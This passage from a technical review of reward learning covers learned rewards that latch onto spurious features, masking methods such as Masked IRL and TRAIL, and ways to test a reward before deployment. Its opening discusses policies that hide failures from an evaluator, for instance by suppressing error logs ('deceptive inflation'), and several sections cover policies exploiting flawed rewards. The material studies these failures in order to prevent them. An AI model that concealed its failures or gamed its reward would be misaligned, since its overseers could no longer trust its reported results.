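More suspicion removes this incentive but can create another. An evaluator who considers a hidden failure 90% likely values silence at −5.4. The assistant then scores higher by attempting an installation that will almost certainly fail, because the evaluator rates even a visible failure above doing nothing. In Lang and colleagues' experiment with such an evaluator, standard training produced a policy that attempted the installation when skipping it was best.

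They call the first of these failures *deceptive inflation*, where the evaluator overestimates the policy's behaviour more than the best policy's, and the policy looks better than the best one. The second is *overjustification*, where the evaluator underestimates the policy's behaviour less than the best policy's, but the policy's true return is lower. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. They also prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $G$ must show at least one of these failures relative to any policy that is optimal for $G$ but not for $G_{\text{obs}}$.

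If the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs, the reward model can take them into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four very small test cases with a simulated evaluator. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore reveal only an average of the values of success with and without suppressed errors. A reward that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors fits them as well as the true reward does, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

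### Why held-out accuracy doesn't reveal a wrong mask

The usual check on a reward network is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so a spurious feature predicts the labels equally well in both. In Reacher, none of the test recordings came from a policy trained to maximise the learned reward, and the network could score 96.6% without being tested on an arm spinning at full speed.

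A more accurate learned reward can still yield a worse policy. When Tien and colleagues increased the Reacher data from 780 comparisons to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Its success rate rose slightly, from 4% to 10%. In experiments with errors in the labels, some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5%.

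Because the true reward was known, they could also measure how far each learned reward was from it using EPIC, a distance that ignores certain differences that cannot affect which policy is best. The result depends on which states are used for the comparison. On the states in the preference data used for training, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). But the larger network generalised worse, and was further from the true reward on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

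A more recent experiment shows how much an ordinary test can miss. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward networks to prefer a simulated robot that handled the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They then tested the networks on new comparisons with the usual colours and on comparisons with the colours swapped:

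| Task | Input | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the larger cube | State data | 100% | 98.7% |
| Pick up the larger cube | State data | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Pick up the larger cube | Images | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Pull the larger cube | Images | 100% | 5.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network that scored 5.3% had learned almost exactly the wrong preference. The ordinary test can't distinguish it from the pushing network in the top row because both scored 100%, even though the pushing network barely depended on colour.

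Accuracy is somewhat more useful for detecting a mask that hides too much, because a missing relevant feature makes some labels hard to predict. In Feeding, the network without food information had an EPIC distance of 0.684 from the true reward even on its own training states, compared with 0.165 for the network with that information. A designer who doesn't know the true reward could put a hidden feature back and check whether the predictions improve. But a spurious feature can improve them too, so a person still has to decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.

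*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm with seven joints that estimates how well any of the rewards it can represent explains a person's demonstrations and corrections. If none explains them well, the reward may be missing a feature, so the robot relies less on what it has inferred from them. This method wouldn't detect a spurious feature like cube colour, which explains the training data perfectly.

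### Testing a mask before deployment

The most direct test is to train a policy on the masked reward in simulation. If the policy behaves badly, the designer can compare its score under the learned reward with the score of a demonstration or some other behaviour known to be good. In Reacher, the spinning arm scored higher than the good policy, so the learned reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues found the opposite in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With the most data, the trained policy was also poor, but it scored only 191 under the learned reward, while a good policy scored 816. The reward ranked the two correctly, so the problem was in the reinforcement learning, and changing the mask would not have helped.

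Designers can also look for exploits before a policy finds them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses an optimiser to construct behaviours that the reward network scores as highly as possible, which a person then labels. If the person gives a high-scoring behaviour a low label, the designer has found something a policy could exploit. The method also constructs behaviours the network is most uncertain about, since labels for these are likely to change the reward.

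In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for the responsible input using *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each input. For images, they blurred one region at a time and measured how much the reward changed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the most influential region was the score display. This wasn't the case in Breakout, an Atari game that also displays the score, because its score changes one step after the reward. A designer who checked only Breakout might have concluded that the display was harmless.

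A saliency map can suggest a fault but doesn't prove one. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that explanations based on these maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify, and recommended using the maps for exploration. Michaud and colleagues therefore also tested inputs they had edited by hand. In one small grid world, an agent earned reward for reaching a goal square. The saliency map suggested that the reward network had learned to give reward whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal covers it. When they deleted the goal from the image, the network gave nearly the full reward even though the agent had not reached the goal.

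Swapping the cubes' colours is a test of the same kind. For a robot arm, the designer could change the elbow angle while keeping the blocks where they are. With an explicit mask, the score can change only if the elbow angle affects one of the kept features, so a changed score would reveal a leak. The designer should also check that the score drops after a change that ought to matter, such as removing the food from the spoon. This is the simplest way to find a mask that hides too much.

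An incorrect reward doesn't always lead to a bad policy. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to the grid world, the network's rewards were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because the agent still had a reason to go to a goal. The same reward would fail if the agent could destroy the goals, because the agent would earn reward for doing so.

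Another warning sign is a policy that moves far from the reward network's training data. Tien and colleagues estimated this by training a separate network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings. Their measure, a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 4.7 for the Feeding policy whose reward network had all the relevant features and 45.7 for the one whose reward network lacked food information. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, since removing the distractors in Feeding also raised the divergence, from 4.7 to 7.0.

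They then tried subtracting a penalty for this divergence from the learned reward, which made performance worse. The penalty was the output of a fixed network, and the policy appeared to exploit that too. Collecting new labels didn't solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten new episodes from the current policy, generated preferences for them and continued training both networks, but the policy still performed poorly while the reward network's test error stayed low. Christiano and colleagues had reported that fresh comparisons prevented exploitation, so the benefit may depend on the task or on how training uses the new labels. When a test reveals a wrong mask, correcting the inputs and retraining is therefore safer than relying on more labels. A soft mask, which weakens a doubtful feature's influence without deleting it, can reduce the harm from a mistake.

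## Who decides which features are relevant?

When a robot's state is a list of named variables, such as the height of a mug or the position of a laptop, an explicit mask takes one line of code. Somebody still has to decide which variables to keep, and demonstrations alone can't settle the matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, explain why with a model in which a person demonstrates a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

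$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, f_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $f_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ over the trajectory, $w_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. We can infer only the product $\beta_i w_i$ from the recordings. If the mug passes 10 centimetres from the laptop in one recording and 60 centimetres from it in the next, the person may not care about the laptop ($w_i = 0$), or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to pay attention to it ($\beta_i = 0$). More recordings of the same kind would not help us tell these explanations apart.

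A policy trained by behavioural cloning can partly learn which features are relevant. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) multiplies the policy's input by a mask that the network learns while training to predict the expert's actions. If the colour of the table varies but the expert's actions don't vary with it, training favours suppressing the colour. The same approach doesn't help a discriminator, because irrelevant variables often predict its label, and training would then give them more weight. For a learned reward, information about which features are relevant therefore has to come from outside the demonstrations.

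### Engineers and users

Zhu and colleagues chose the inputs for block stacking themselves, which was reasonable because they knew the tasks, and these didn't change. An engineer's list works less well when relevance depends on the user, since some people mind a mug near the laptop and others don't. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) add that a good list is hard for both experts and novices to write, and that the reward can't depend on a feature nobody thought to include.

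One alternative is to ask the user directly. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, consider a car that learns a driving style from comparisons. After showing trajectories $A$ and $B$, it asks which one the user prefers and which feature mattered most. Their model of the second answer can be written as

$$P(\text{user names } i) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\big|w_i\,(f_i(A)-f_i(B))\big|\big).$$

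Suppose the trajectories differ by 4 units in distance to other cars and by 1 unit in speed, and the user names distance. With $\beta = 1$ and weights of 0.5 on both features, this answer has a probability of 82%. If the weight on distance were only 0.1, the probability would be 48%. The answer is therefore evidence that distance matters. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't show whether the user wants more distance or less, which has to be inferred from the comparison. The user can also only name features already on the robot's list.

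Merker and colleagues' program asks only about features that the demonstrators seem to have neglected. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where the demonstrator either did or didn't pursue that feature. For example, if the distance to the laptop varies so widely that the demonstrators may have neglected it, the robot says it is uncertain about this distance and requests more demonstrations.

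In one study, 12 people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm carrying a mug. Three new demonstrations per task improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature. Without guidance, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse (−0.018), and having people watch the robot perform the task first didn't help (−0.016). These changes are small. The robot also always named the correct feature, and the participants had been told that all four features mattered, so the study shows that naming a feature directs people's attention to it, but not how well people can tell a robot that a feature is irrelevant.

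Guiding an arm by hand is also tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same team replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Separate groups of 12 people rated the two methods on a standard workload questionnaire, and physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. The difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) could easily be due to chance.

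### What a language model can contribute

A language model can guess what most people would care about in a task. In the simulations for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues gave a language model a task description and eight features, and asked which features a typical person would consider necessary. They meant this step to remove the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker before the robot asked anyone about them.

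Peng, Li and colleagues found that such guesses work better when the language model also has an example of what the robot gets wrong. Their method starts with an incomplete feature list, learns a reward from the demonstrations, and computes the best trajectory under that reward. The language model receives this trajectory and a demonstration, names one feature that explains the difference, and writes code to compute it. The cycle repeats until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

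They compared this with asking the model for all the features at once. The table gives results for a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug to goals that weren't in the demonstrations, where 1 is the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. Each column is a different feature that the robot had to discover:

| Source of the features | Distance to laptop | Height above table | Mug upright | Distance to human |
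|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, comparing trajectories | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model, from the description only | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| None (reward uses the full 97-number state) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random trajectory | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With the full state and only a few demonstrations, the learned reward was hardly better than choosing at random. The language model did better from the description alone, but it tended to list many irrelevant features. The comparison method used the true features to decide when to stop, an advantage it wouldn't have in a home. *ELEMENTAL* similarly combines language guidance with visual demonstrations and uses the demonstrations to set the feature weights. It reports 42.3% better task success than earlier work.

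### Turning an instruction into a mask

Guessing what people usually want fails for a user with unusual wishes. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to translate what the user said. (IRL is *inverse reinforcement learning*, the recovery of a reward from demonstrations.) A robot arm has to hand over a coffee mug, and its state consists of 19 numbers: the gripper's position (3) and rotation (9), the positions of a human (3) and a laptop (3), and the height of the table (1). The user demonstrates the task and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model then marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0), which gives a mask $m$. For this instruction, a sensible mask would keep the horizontal coordinates of the gripper and the laptop, 4 of the 19 numbers.

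A single reward network $r$ handles every instruction. It takes the instruction in numerical form and uses it to rescale and shift the state variables before computing a reward. In principle, the network could learn without the mask to ignore the human when the instruction mentions only the laptop. The method uses the mask because the network may not learn this from a few demonstrations.

In outline, training minimises

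$$-\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\log\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\int e^{R(\tau')}d\tau'} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\epsilon}\Big[\big|\,r(s)-r\big(s+(1-m)\odot\epsilon\big)\big|\Big].$$

The sum over the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is the *maximum-entropy* objective. $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, and the fraction is the probability that a person would choose that trajectory, assuming this probability grows exponentially with reward. Minimising the sum raises the reward of the demonstrations relative to the other trajectories the arm could have taken. The expectation is the *masking loss*, which adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the variables marked irrelevant ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry) and penalises any resulting change in the reward.

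Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction is about the laptop, but the network has learned to add 0.3 to the reward for every metre the human stands further to the left. If the noise moves the human by half a metre, the reward changes by 0.15. With $\lambda = 10$, the strength used in the simulations, this adds 1.5 to the loss. The penalty disappears if the reward no longer depends on where the human stands, so training will remove that dependence unless it improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than 1.5.

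This is implicit masking. An explicit mask would give the network $m \odot s$, with the irrelevant variables set to zero, so the human's position could not affect the reward at all.

### Clarifying an instruction

People often leave out part of an instruction, such as the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). *Masked IRL* handles this by giving a language model the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same start and goal. If the user says "Stay away" and the demonstrated path bends around the laptop where the shortest path would have crossed it, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". The method depends on this detour, so if the shortest path already avoids everything the user cares about, the demonstration gives the model little evidence of what the instruction left out.

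Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this on six preferences, each concerning the distance to one object. The rewritten instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. They also compared the resulting masks with the true ones. In the table, *precision* is the share of kept variables that were relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant variables that the mask kept:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
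|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

When the instruction was ambiguous, the language model mostly erred by keeping irrelevant variables. Clarifying the instruction removed many of them, but the model also dropped slightly more of the relevant variables than before, probably because a model that picks the wrong object deletes the right one.

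On new preferences, the reward trained with clarified instructions and the masking loss had a 21.4% higher *win rate* than an unmasked one trained on the ambiguous instructions. The win rate is how often the reward ranks two unseen trajectories in the correct order. This result is somewhat optimistic because the team ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which can be identified only by knowing the true preferences.

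### When the mask contains errors

The main simulation used clear instructions and a wider range of preferences. Its five features were the distances to the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face, and the orientation of the mug. A simulated user could want more of each feature, want less of it, or not care about it. Excluding the user who cares about nothing, this gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained networks on 40 of these preferences and then briefly on 30 new ones. They tried both kinds of masking with the true masks and again with masks from the language model.

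With the true masks, explicit and implicit masking both outperformed the unmasked network. With the language model's masks, implicit masking still outperformed the unmasked network, but explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because more demonstrations can't restore a deleted variable. With few demonstrations, even a faulty mask may help by leaving the network less to memorise.

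The headline results of *Masked IRL* are up to 15% better performance and up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that feed the instruction to the network without a mask. The paper compares implicit and explicit masking separately, and reports that explicit masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations to reach comparable performance.

It is less certain that wrongly deleted variables caused the trouble. For clear instructions about a single object, the language model's recall was 1.000, so an explicit mask would have deleted nothing relevant. The main experiment also included instructions about several features, where mistaken deletions seem more likely, but recall on single-object instructions doesn't measure how common they were.

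A soft mask can leave some influence to a variable that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant. If that variable is the laptop's position, the masking loss penalizes dependence on it, but the network can keep some dependence because it helps fit the demonstrations. A spurious variable that predicts the demonstrations well can survive in the same way, so a soft mask can't guarantee protection. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and $\lambda$ only sets how strong the evidence from the demonstrations has to be. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot. Neither kind of masking suppresses irrelevant variables that the language model marked as relevant.

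Even a faithful translation of an instruction can produce a bad mask. "Stay away from the laptop" leads to a mask that hides the human, so the reward gives the arm no reason to avoid hitting them. This didn't matter in the simulations because the simulated users were indifferent to the features they didn't mention, but real users leave out many things they care about.

### Choosing how strict to be

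Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, whose reward networks confused the size of a cube with its colour, compared a strict and a lenient way of using a person's stated reason. Each comparison came with a sentence such as "the cube is larger", which a language model turned into a direction in the network's internal representation of a trajectory. The reward then splits into a part along that direction, $r_\parallel$, and the remainder, $r_\perp$. Training requires $r_\parallel$ to explain the preference. The strict version also adds the penalty

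$$\big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2,$$

so that everything unrelated to the reason should count equally for both trajectories. The lenient version only encourages the difference in $r_\parallel$ to be larger than the difference in $r_\perp$.

Each network was trained on two tasks, picking up the larger cube and placing it. On the picking task with the colours swapped, accuracy was 60.0% without reasons, 63.3% with the lenient version and 82.0% with the strict one. The lenient version did better in a different test, where the preferences had several possible reasons and the background colour was misleading. Its accuracy for pushing an object was 79.3%, against 71.3% for the strict version. Strictness seems to help when the stated reason explains the whole preference and to do harm when it explains only part of it. The strict version also coped fairly well with missing reasons, reaching 78.3%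 on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. However, a program generated all the reasons from the true reward, and people's reasons would probably be vaguer and sometimes wrong.

*Asking Smarter Questions* varies the strictness with the language model's confidence. Merker and colleagues represent the reward as a weighted sum of features and start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights. For a feature that the language model labels irrelevant, the prior is centred on zero and acts like a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i w_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ grows with the estimated probability that the feature is irrelevant. For features that the demonstrations neglected, the prior is flat, so the user's answers to comparison questions determine the weight. The robot picks the questions expected to reduce its uncertainty the most, and these mainly concern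 the neglected features.

In simulation, this prior raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard training that started from the demonstrations alone. Penalising only the irrelevant features also helped, but less. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the neglected features. When the program mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, the reward was worse at first but recovered as the program received answers.

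Telling users which feature to focus on improved the learned reward in a study with 12 people. But someone who considers only the distance to the human gives no information about how to weigh it against the distance to the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions that focused on one feature and then declined. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

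### Little pressure to exploit the reward

None of the experiments on *Masked IRL*, targeted questions or stated reasons trained a policy at length by trial and error against the learned reward, so they give only indirect evidence about exploitation. The strongest test of *Masked IRL* used a real robot arm and 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The program scored a fixed set of test trajectories with the learned reward and picked the one with the highest score. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measured the *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen trajectory was than the best in the set. Compared with the unmasked network, implicit masking lowered the regret by 59.4% with true masks and by 44.8% with the language model's masks.

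Picking the highest-scoring trajectory does test the reward somewhat, since a trajectory that it greatly overvalues will be chosen. But a fixed set of test trajectories is unlikely to contain anything as extreme as the spinning arm in Reacher. Merker and colleagues' simulations have the same limitation because they average the 20 highest-scoring trajectories from a fixed collection. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues did train policies, and those trained on rewards learned with reasons succeeded more often than those trained on rewards learned without them. However, they used *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from existing recordings, so the policy could not try new behaviour and find other ways to get a high score from the reward network.

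Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also tested on the real arm whether irrelevant variables still affected the reward. They added noise to those variables and measured how much the reward varied. It varied less with implicit masking than with explicit masking or no mask. The comparison with explicit masking is odd, because an explicit mask without errors would give zero variance. The variation presumably came from irrelevant variables that the language model had kept. But the masking loss doesn't penalise those either, so it isn't clear why implicit masking did better.

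## What if the observations are images and the irrelevant features cannot be listed?

When a reward network receives camera images, no single input variable can be deleted to remove an irrelevant feature. Each number in a list of joint angles and block positions always measures the same thing, but a pixel may show the orange block at one step and the gripper at the next. A single pixel also mixes several features. The brightness of a point on the block depends on the block's colour, the angle of its surface and the lamp above the table. Deleting the pixels that show the arm would often remove part of the block behind it, and keeping the pixels that show the block would also keep the effect of the lamp's brightness.

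Relevant and irrelevant features can even be of the same kind. If the arm has to lift a red block while a blue and a green one lie nearby, the reward network must locate the red block and ignore the positions of the others. The masking loss for named variables adds noise to entries on a list, but an image has no entry for the position of the blue block, so the designer has to specify what is irrelevant in some other way.

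### Frames that contain no task behaviour

Żołna and colleagues let the designer specify irrelevant features by example. Their method, TRAIL (Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning), uses two *constraining sets* of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the policy's episodes. The designer chooses them so that the two sets differ only in spurious features. By default, they are the first 10 frames of every episode, which cover half a second or a second, depending on the robot, so the arm has hardly moved. If the discriminator can still distinguish demonstrations from the policy's episodes using these frames, it must be relying on something like the lighting, the colour of the gripper or the blocks' starting positions.

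Training then penalises the discriminator for telling the early frames apart. Write $G(s_E,s_\pi)$ for the usual GAIL objective, computed on a batch of demonstration frames $s_E$ and policy frames $s_\pi$. The TRAIL discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_\pi)\;-\;\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{acc}(\hat s_E,\hat s_\pi)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_\pi),$$

where $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_\pi$ come from the constraining sets. The accuracy, acc, is the share of these early frames that the discriminator classifies correctly, with equal numbers from each set. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

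To follow one update, suppose the discriminator computes just two features from an image: progress on the task, $x$, and brightness, $z$. Its logit is $wx+vz$, with $w=1.35$ and $v=0.85$. In ordinary frames, $x$ and $z$ are both 1 for the demonstrator and both −1 for the policy. Early frames have the same difference in brightness, but $x=0$ because nothing has happened yet. (The numbers are invented.)

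1. The discriminator scores one frame of each kind. The ordinary frames get 0.9 for the demonstrator and 0.1 for the policy, and the early frames get 0.7 and 0.3.
2. It has classified both early frames correctly, so its accuracy on them is 100% and the penalty applies.
3. The ordinary frames push both weights up, each by an amount proportional to the remaining error, $0.1+0.1=0.2$.
4. The early frames push $v$ down by $0.3+0.3=0.6$. They leave $w$ alone because $x=0$.
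5. Overall, $w$ rises in proportion to 0.2 and $v$ falls in proportion to 0.4.

The policy then trains on the updated discriminator's reward, as in GAIL. After many updates, $v$ is close to zero and the discriminator does no better than chance on the early frames. The penalty switches off once its accuracy drops below one half. Without this cutoff, training would teach the discriminator to swap the labels on the early frames, which would also require brightness.

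The constraint also counteracts the drift towards spurious features. In this example, once only brightness separates the policy from the demonstrator, it separates the early frames exactly as well as the ordinary ones. The two terms of the discriminator's objective then cancel, so using brightness does not improve the objective.

With TRAIL, the designer has to know when the task begins, but not which features are spurious. However, the first frames show only the spurious features that are present from the start. If a human operator moves the arm in a distinctive way, the constraint doesn't cover it because the movement appears later. Żołna and colleagues expected constraining sets that capture only some kinds of irrelevance to help anyway, but acknowledged that suitable sets may be hard or impossible to construct when the differences change during an episode.

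They also tried building the sets by sending the arm random commands, both in the demonstrator's setting and in the policy's. This worked about as well as early frames in the one task where they compared the two, but it requires access to the demonstrator's setup. In two other tasks, any number of early frames from 1 to 20 worked well, and performance gradually declined with more. Later frames probably show the task itself, so the penalty starts to remove relevant features.

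### What the ordinary discriminators had memorised

In TRAIL's main test, a simulated arm had to lift a red block. When a blue and a green block were added to the table, ordinary discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions.

Żołna and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by drawing the starting positions of the policy's training episodes from the demonstrations, so that the extra blocks no longer distinguished the two. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the tests still used new starting positions. They also recorded 25 more demonstrations that they did not use for training. The ordinary discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it misclassified the new ones as the policy's behaviour. The TRAIL discriminator gave similar scores to both sets.

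A generic method against memorising, such as a penalty that keeps the network smooth, is hard to use here because the discriminator must work out block positions from the image to reward lifting. A penalty strong enough to blur the positions of the extra blocks would also blur the position of the red one.

A systematic difference is even harder to handle. If the gripper is darker in every demonstration, using its colour is not overfitting, so a method that prevents overfitting need not stop it. Żołna and colleagues add that spurious features are often easier to exploit than relevant ones, and that strong regularisation would then make the problem worse.

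Their experiments support most of this argument. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. Another generic restriction, combined with early stopping, worked better than the argument would suggest. It gave the discriminator the image only through a fixed network with random weights. Only this method and TRAIL did better than behavioural cloning with the extra blocks, though this method scored lower than TRAIL and eventually overfitted.

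### Why TRAIL also needed augmentation

*Data augmentation* means changing the training images at random in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Żołna and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise and sometimes dropped one of the cameras. The table gives approximate scores for lifting, where each of the 200 steps in an episode earns 1 point if the block is in the air. They are the best scores from the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs:

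| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift the red block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation alone gave about 30 and the constraint alone about 10, but together they gave about 180. This may be because, without augmentation, the discriminator could memorise the early frames separately. It could then satisfy the penalty by not telling those frames apart, while still using the extra blocks to recognise the later frames of each demonstration.

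Small differences in the table probably mean little, since TRAIL scored higher with the extra blocks than without them, but the gap between 180 and 30 is much too large to dismiss.

TRAIL also worked when the two settings differed systematically. With a light gripper in one and a dark gripper in the other, its policy lifted the block better than the human demonstrators had, while GAIL with early stopping got worse despite augmentation. On four tasks without deliberate distractions (lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block), TRAIL matched the demonstrators, while GAIL with early stopping always did worse and failed completely at insertion. All of these experiments were in simulation. Żołna and colleagues presented the final version of the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020.

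### Removing whatever reveals the setting

An older approach trains the discriminator to discard any information about where an image came from. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, wanted a policy to learn from demonstrations filmed from another angle. They split the discriminator into a *feature extractor* $F$, which turns the image into a short list of numbers, and a classifier $C$, which uses those numbers to judge whether the behaviour is expert. A second classifier, $B$, uses the same numbers to guess the *domain*, meaning the demonstrator's setting or the policy's. Training solves

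$$\min_{F,\,C}\;\max_{B}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}(C,F)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}(B,F),$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a classification loss. $B$ learns to recognise the domain, and $F$ learns to compute features from which $B$ can't recognise it but $C$ can still recognise expert behaviour. In practice, a single backward pass does both, because the algorithm flips the sign of the training signal between $B$ and $F$.

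This requires recordings of both good and bad behaviour in the demonstrator's setting. If every recording from that setting showed expert behaviour, "expert" and "demonstrator's setting" would be almost the same label, and removing information about one would also remove information about the other. TRAIL does not require recordings of failure.

Stadie and colleagues tested three simple simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-link arm and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. Strong performance on all three tasks required removing domain information. The result depended on $\lambda$, because a low value left the domain recognisable and a high value destroyed information about the task.

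The method assumes that the task doesn't require any of the features that reveal the domain. This assumption was false for the pendulum when the camera angle changed. The remaining features contained too little information to balance the pole, and the method failed. Stadie and colleagues therefore changed only the pole's colour.

Żołna and colleagues also tried domain-invariant features on their robot tasks, but the features didn't adequately prevent spurious associations. These associations could form even though the demonstrator and the policy worked in the same scene.

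### Limiting the amount of information

An *information bottleneck* restricts how much the discriminator can learn about each image and leaves the choice of content to training. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, put an encoder $E$ in front of the discriminator. It turns each image $o$ into a noisy code $z$, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training minimises

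$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z\mid o)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\big]-I_c\Big).$$

The KL term measures how far the code for an image departs from a bell-shaped distribution shared by all images. Its average is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the image. The weight $\beta$ rises automatically when this average is above the limit $I_c$ and falls when it is below. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes 1 bit, so a limit below that forces the discriminator to make mistakes. It then can't score every policy frame near 0, so the reward stays informative.

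In their video experiment, a simulated humanoid had to learn to run by imitating a clip of 64 × 64 pixel frames. The policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run, but those trained with ordinary GAIL or with a reward based on the pixel-by-pixel difference from the clip did not. Saliency maps suggested that the discriminator with the bottleneck responded to coherent patches around the character, while the ordinary discriminator's responses had less structure. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues noted that their videos came mainly from synthetic scenes, and real footage contains far more details that a discriminator could use.

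They also froze learned rewards and used them to train new policies in a mirrored maze. In the harder of two mazes, the return was 74.0 with the bottleneck and −0.2 with a standard method, while the demonstrator scored 153.2. The same noisy encoder without any limit on information reached 62.3, and results varied widely between runs, so the limit may have added little there. The limit made a clearer difference in the easier maze, where the return was −10.0 with it and −25.5 without it, and the demonstrator scored −5.1.

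The bottleneck relies on spurious features taking more information to encode than relevant ones. This is plausible for a cluttered background but false for the lamp, because "bright" or "dark" takes very little information to encode and separates the two classes well. A tight limit may therefore remove the block's position and keep the brightness.

### Changing the image or painting parts of it out

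Augmentation works when the designer can specify a change that affects only spurious features. Brightness is easy to vary, but varying the position of the blue block requires a way to move it within the image without disturbing the red one.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) used augmentation in a more complex virtual world, where a simulated robot follows typed instructions in a room full of toys. The discriminator received short videos and the text. The group warned that such a network can memorise the exact colour of one patch of pixels in one demonstration and ignore what happened in that demonstration, so they randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and sheared the images. They also trained the discriminator to judge whether an instruction and a video came from the same episode, which favours features mentioned in the instruction, such as a red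 robot.

In a test with 40,498 human episodes of putting an object on a bed, GAIL with both of these measures never improved on its untrained starting point. Adding GAIL to behavioural cloning did help, and the best policy came from combining the two and regularising both the policy and the discriminator. But the group didn't try regularising only one network, so the result doesn't show how much the discriminator's restrictions contributed.

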